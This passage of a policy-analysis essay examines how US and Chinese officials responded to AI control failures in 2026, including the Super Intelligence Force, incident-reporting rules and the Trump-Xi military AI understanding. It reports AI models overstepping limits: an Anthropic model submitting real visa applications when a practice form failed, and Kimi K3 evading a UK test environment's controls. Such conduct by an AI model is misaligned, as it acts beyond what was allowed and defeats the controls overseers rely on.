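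The leaders met on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. Chinese state media reported that Xi had also asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The conversation may have been the high-level exchange that the White House had promised. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue.

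Bessent said the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would not affect competition between the United States and China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He treated AI as both a shared hazard and a national threat in the same interview.

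### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary.

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the Defense Department's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the federal personnel chief, Scott Kupor. Trump's announcement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), put keeping America's lead before protecting Americans' interests. Clayton described the force's purpose similarly. "The risk of not being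 first is high," he said, because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. Under its charter, the force is meant to review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to respond under existing law.

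*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

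Anthropic told the department on October 8. The task force then called reporting such incidents a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) also called this a mandate. But the task force named no penalties, and on October 17 it was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In the same interview, Clayton said that developers were responsible if their products hacked someone, and that he had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems.

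The force held its first formal meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI's risks, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and the control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules. The force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by about February 12, 2027. On October 16, the NSA, CISA and the government's standards agency, NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train AI.

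The force also put Michael, a defense official, in charge of designing the system through which companies report incidents. The Paris School studies this kind of administrative routine. Reports about malfunctioning commercial software may now go through officials whose job is to prepare for war, even though nobody declared an emergency. The force hasn't yet written the rules that will determine whether the public sees the reports.

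Clayton spoke differently about another case that same week, in which the suspect was foreign. The FBI had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. In *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, Frudd (2026) quotes Clayton as saying the case showed "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative." Clayton also named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not Saudi Arabia, as capable adversaries that the United States had to stay ahead of. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he did not call the case state-sponsored. The comparison is imperfect because spying on a company raises questions about rivals anyway. Still, Clayton used an accusation against one employee to argue for winning a race, while he treated Anthropic's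 malfunction as a company's responsibility.

On November 5, the Justice Department announced a single task force to target misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that in its first guidance, on December 3, the task force told prosecutors to consider whether a company limits what its AI may do on its own, monitors it, and has it independently tested.

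### A Chinese model in a British test

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. If the claim about an arms race is right, Western officials would be quicker to see a national threat in this episode than in similar behavior by an American model. The Straits Times instead cites Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese models can evade controls as American ones do, and mentions no accusation against China. But one news article can't establish how officials in London and Washington reacted.

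The episode also differed from the Hugging Face intrusion in ways that would make any reaction milder. The model didn't break into an outside company. Testers were running it themselves to look for dangerous behavior, so it would have been hard to present the episode as a Chinese attack on Britain. Public concern about Chinese models focused more on their use by hackers and on how close they were to American ones, as in Bessent's remarks and the reaction to Kimi K3's release. A fairer comparison would be a case in which a Chinese company's agents accidentally broke into an American company.

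### Classifying the responses

The table classifies the main official responses. The labels are judgments, and some responses need two.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | China | Xi calls for human control of AI | Shared hazard |
| September 13 | China | Chen warns about American models | National threat |
| September 13–14 | US | Trump and Johnson stress the lead over China | National threat |
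| September 14 | China | Revised safety framework | Domestic regulation |
| September 14 | China | Foreign ministry criticizes "fear-mongering" | National threat, with an appeal for cooperation |
| September | US | Senate and FTC investigations | Domestic regulation |
| September 25 | Both | Incident channel and dialogue | Shared hazard |
| September 29 | US | White House accord | Domestic regulation, though voluntary |
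| October 4 | US | Super Intelligence Force | National threat and domestic regulation |
| October 9 | US | Demand for incident reports | Domestic regulation, in the language of national security |
| November 5 | US | Justice Department task force | National threat and domestic regulation |
| November 16 | US | Tighter limits on China's access to chips | National threat |
| November 19 | Both | Understanding on military AI | Shared hazard |
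| December 3 | US | Guidance for prosecutors | Domestic regulation |

Most entries under "national threat" are speeches or statements of purpose. The clearest exception is the chip limits, which also covered overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. But officials had been arguing about chip sales after spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, and those allegations probably explain the timing of the limits better than the control failures do. The American measures for getting companies to address malfunctioning models all fall under "domestic regulation".

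### Why the response was mild

Nobody died in these incidents, and few people's daily lives changed. Nobody had to do anything because of Anthropic's visa applications, for example, whereas drivers had to line up for gas after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The events of 2026 are therefore a weak guide to what would follow a blackout affecting several million people.

The developers were also American and eventually admitted what their models had done, so officials could hold a company responsible without looking for a foreign culprit. This is probably the main reason nobody blamed China. The different responses to the visa applications and the recording device support this explanation, as does GTG-1002, which also killed nobody but led members of Congress to speak of a national-security threat within weeks.

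It doesn't explain why American officials talked about China anyway. Trump had been saying since long before July that the United States must stay ahead, so he might have said the same in September even if no model had escaped. Based on the list of features drawn from GTG-1002, officials would be expected to mention China less after control failures at American companies. They mentioned China often, but as a competitor that would gain from a slowdown. A researcher testing the list would have to count accusations separately from arguments about competition, because otherwise the existing rivalry would make almost any incident look like a national threat.

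American companies were investing heavily in AI, and a president who wanted that investment had a commercial reason to resist a slowdown even if China were far behind. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that preserved the existing order would protect its position but could also reduce its revenue. Trump also wanted to improve AI's reputation, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the new name, "super intelligence", as part of that effort. He therefore had little reason to tell people that AI threatened their survival.

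### Which steps occurred

People noticed the incidents, which was the first step. The second step occurred only in an altered form. Officials connected China to the response by arguing about who would gain from a slowdown, but they didn't blame China for the incidents or cite them as proof of what China could soon do.

The third step occurred only in part. Johnson described losing the lead as a national-security threat and Clayton described winning as a necessity, but neither asked for emergency powers. The audience therefore had little to accept or reject at the fourth step. The limited evidence suggests that the public wanted something else, since voters showed their dislike of AI in the November elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate the companies.

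The fifth step did not occur. None of the measures was a crash program, and the force could only recommend changes. The American government's most forceful intervention of the year, the export controls on Anthropic's models, came in June, before the disclosures began. China was responding to a new capability when it tried to match Mythos. Its effort resembles the sixth step, but there was no American crash program to respond to.

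It is too early to judge the seventh step, but rivalry could raise the risk of catastrophe without the steps in between. Fear of China could prevent stricter rules that an incident would otherwise have led to, which would leave the world less safe even if no government sped up AI development. It is hard to tell how often this happened in 2026, because Trump had opposed strict rules before any of the models escaped.
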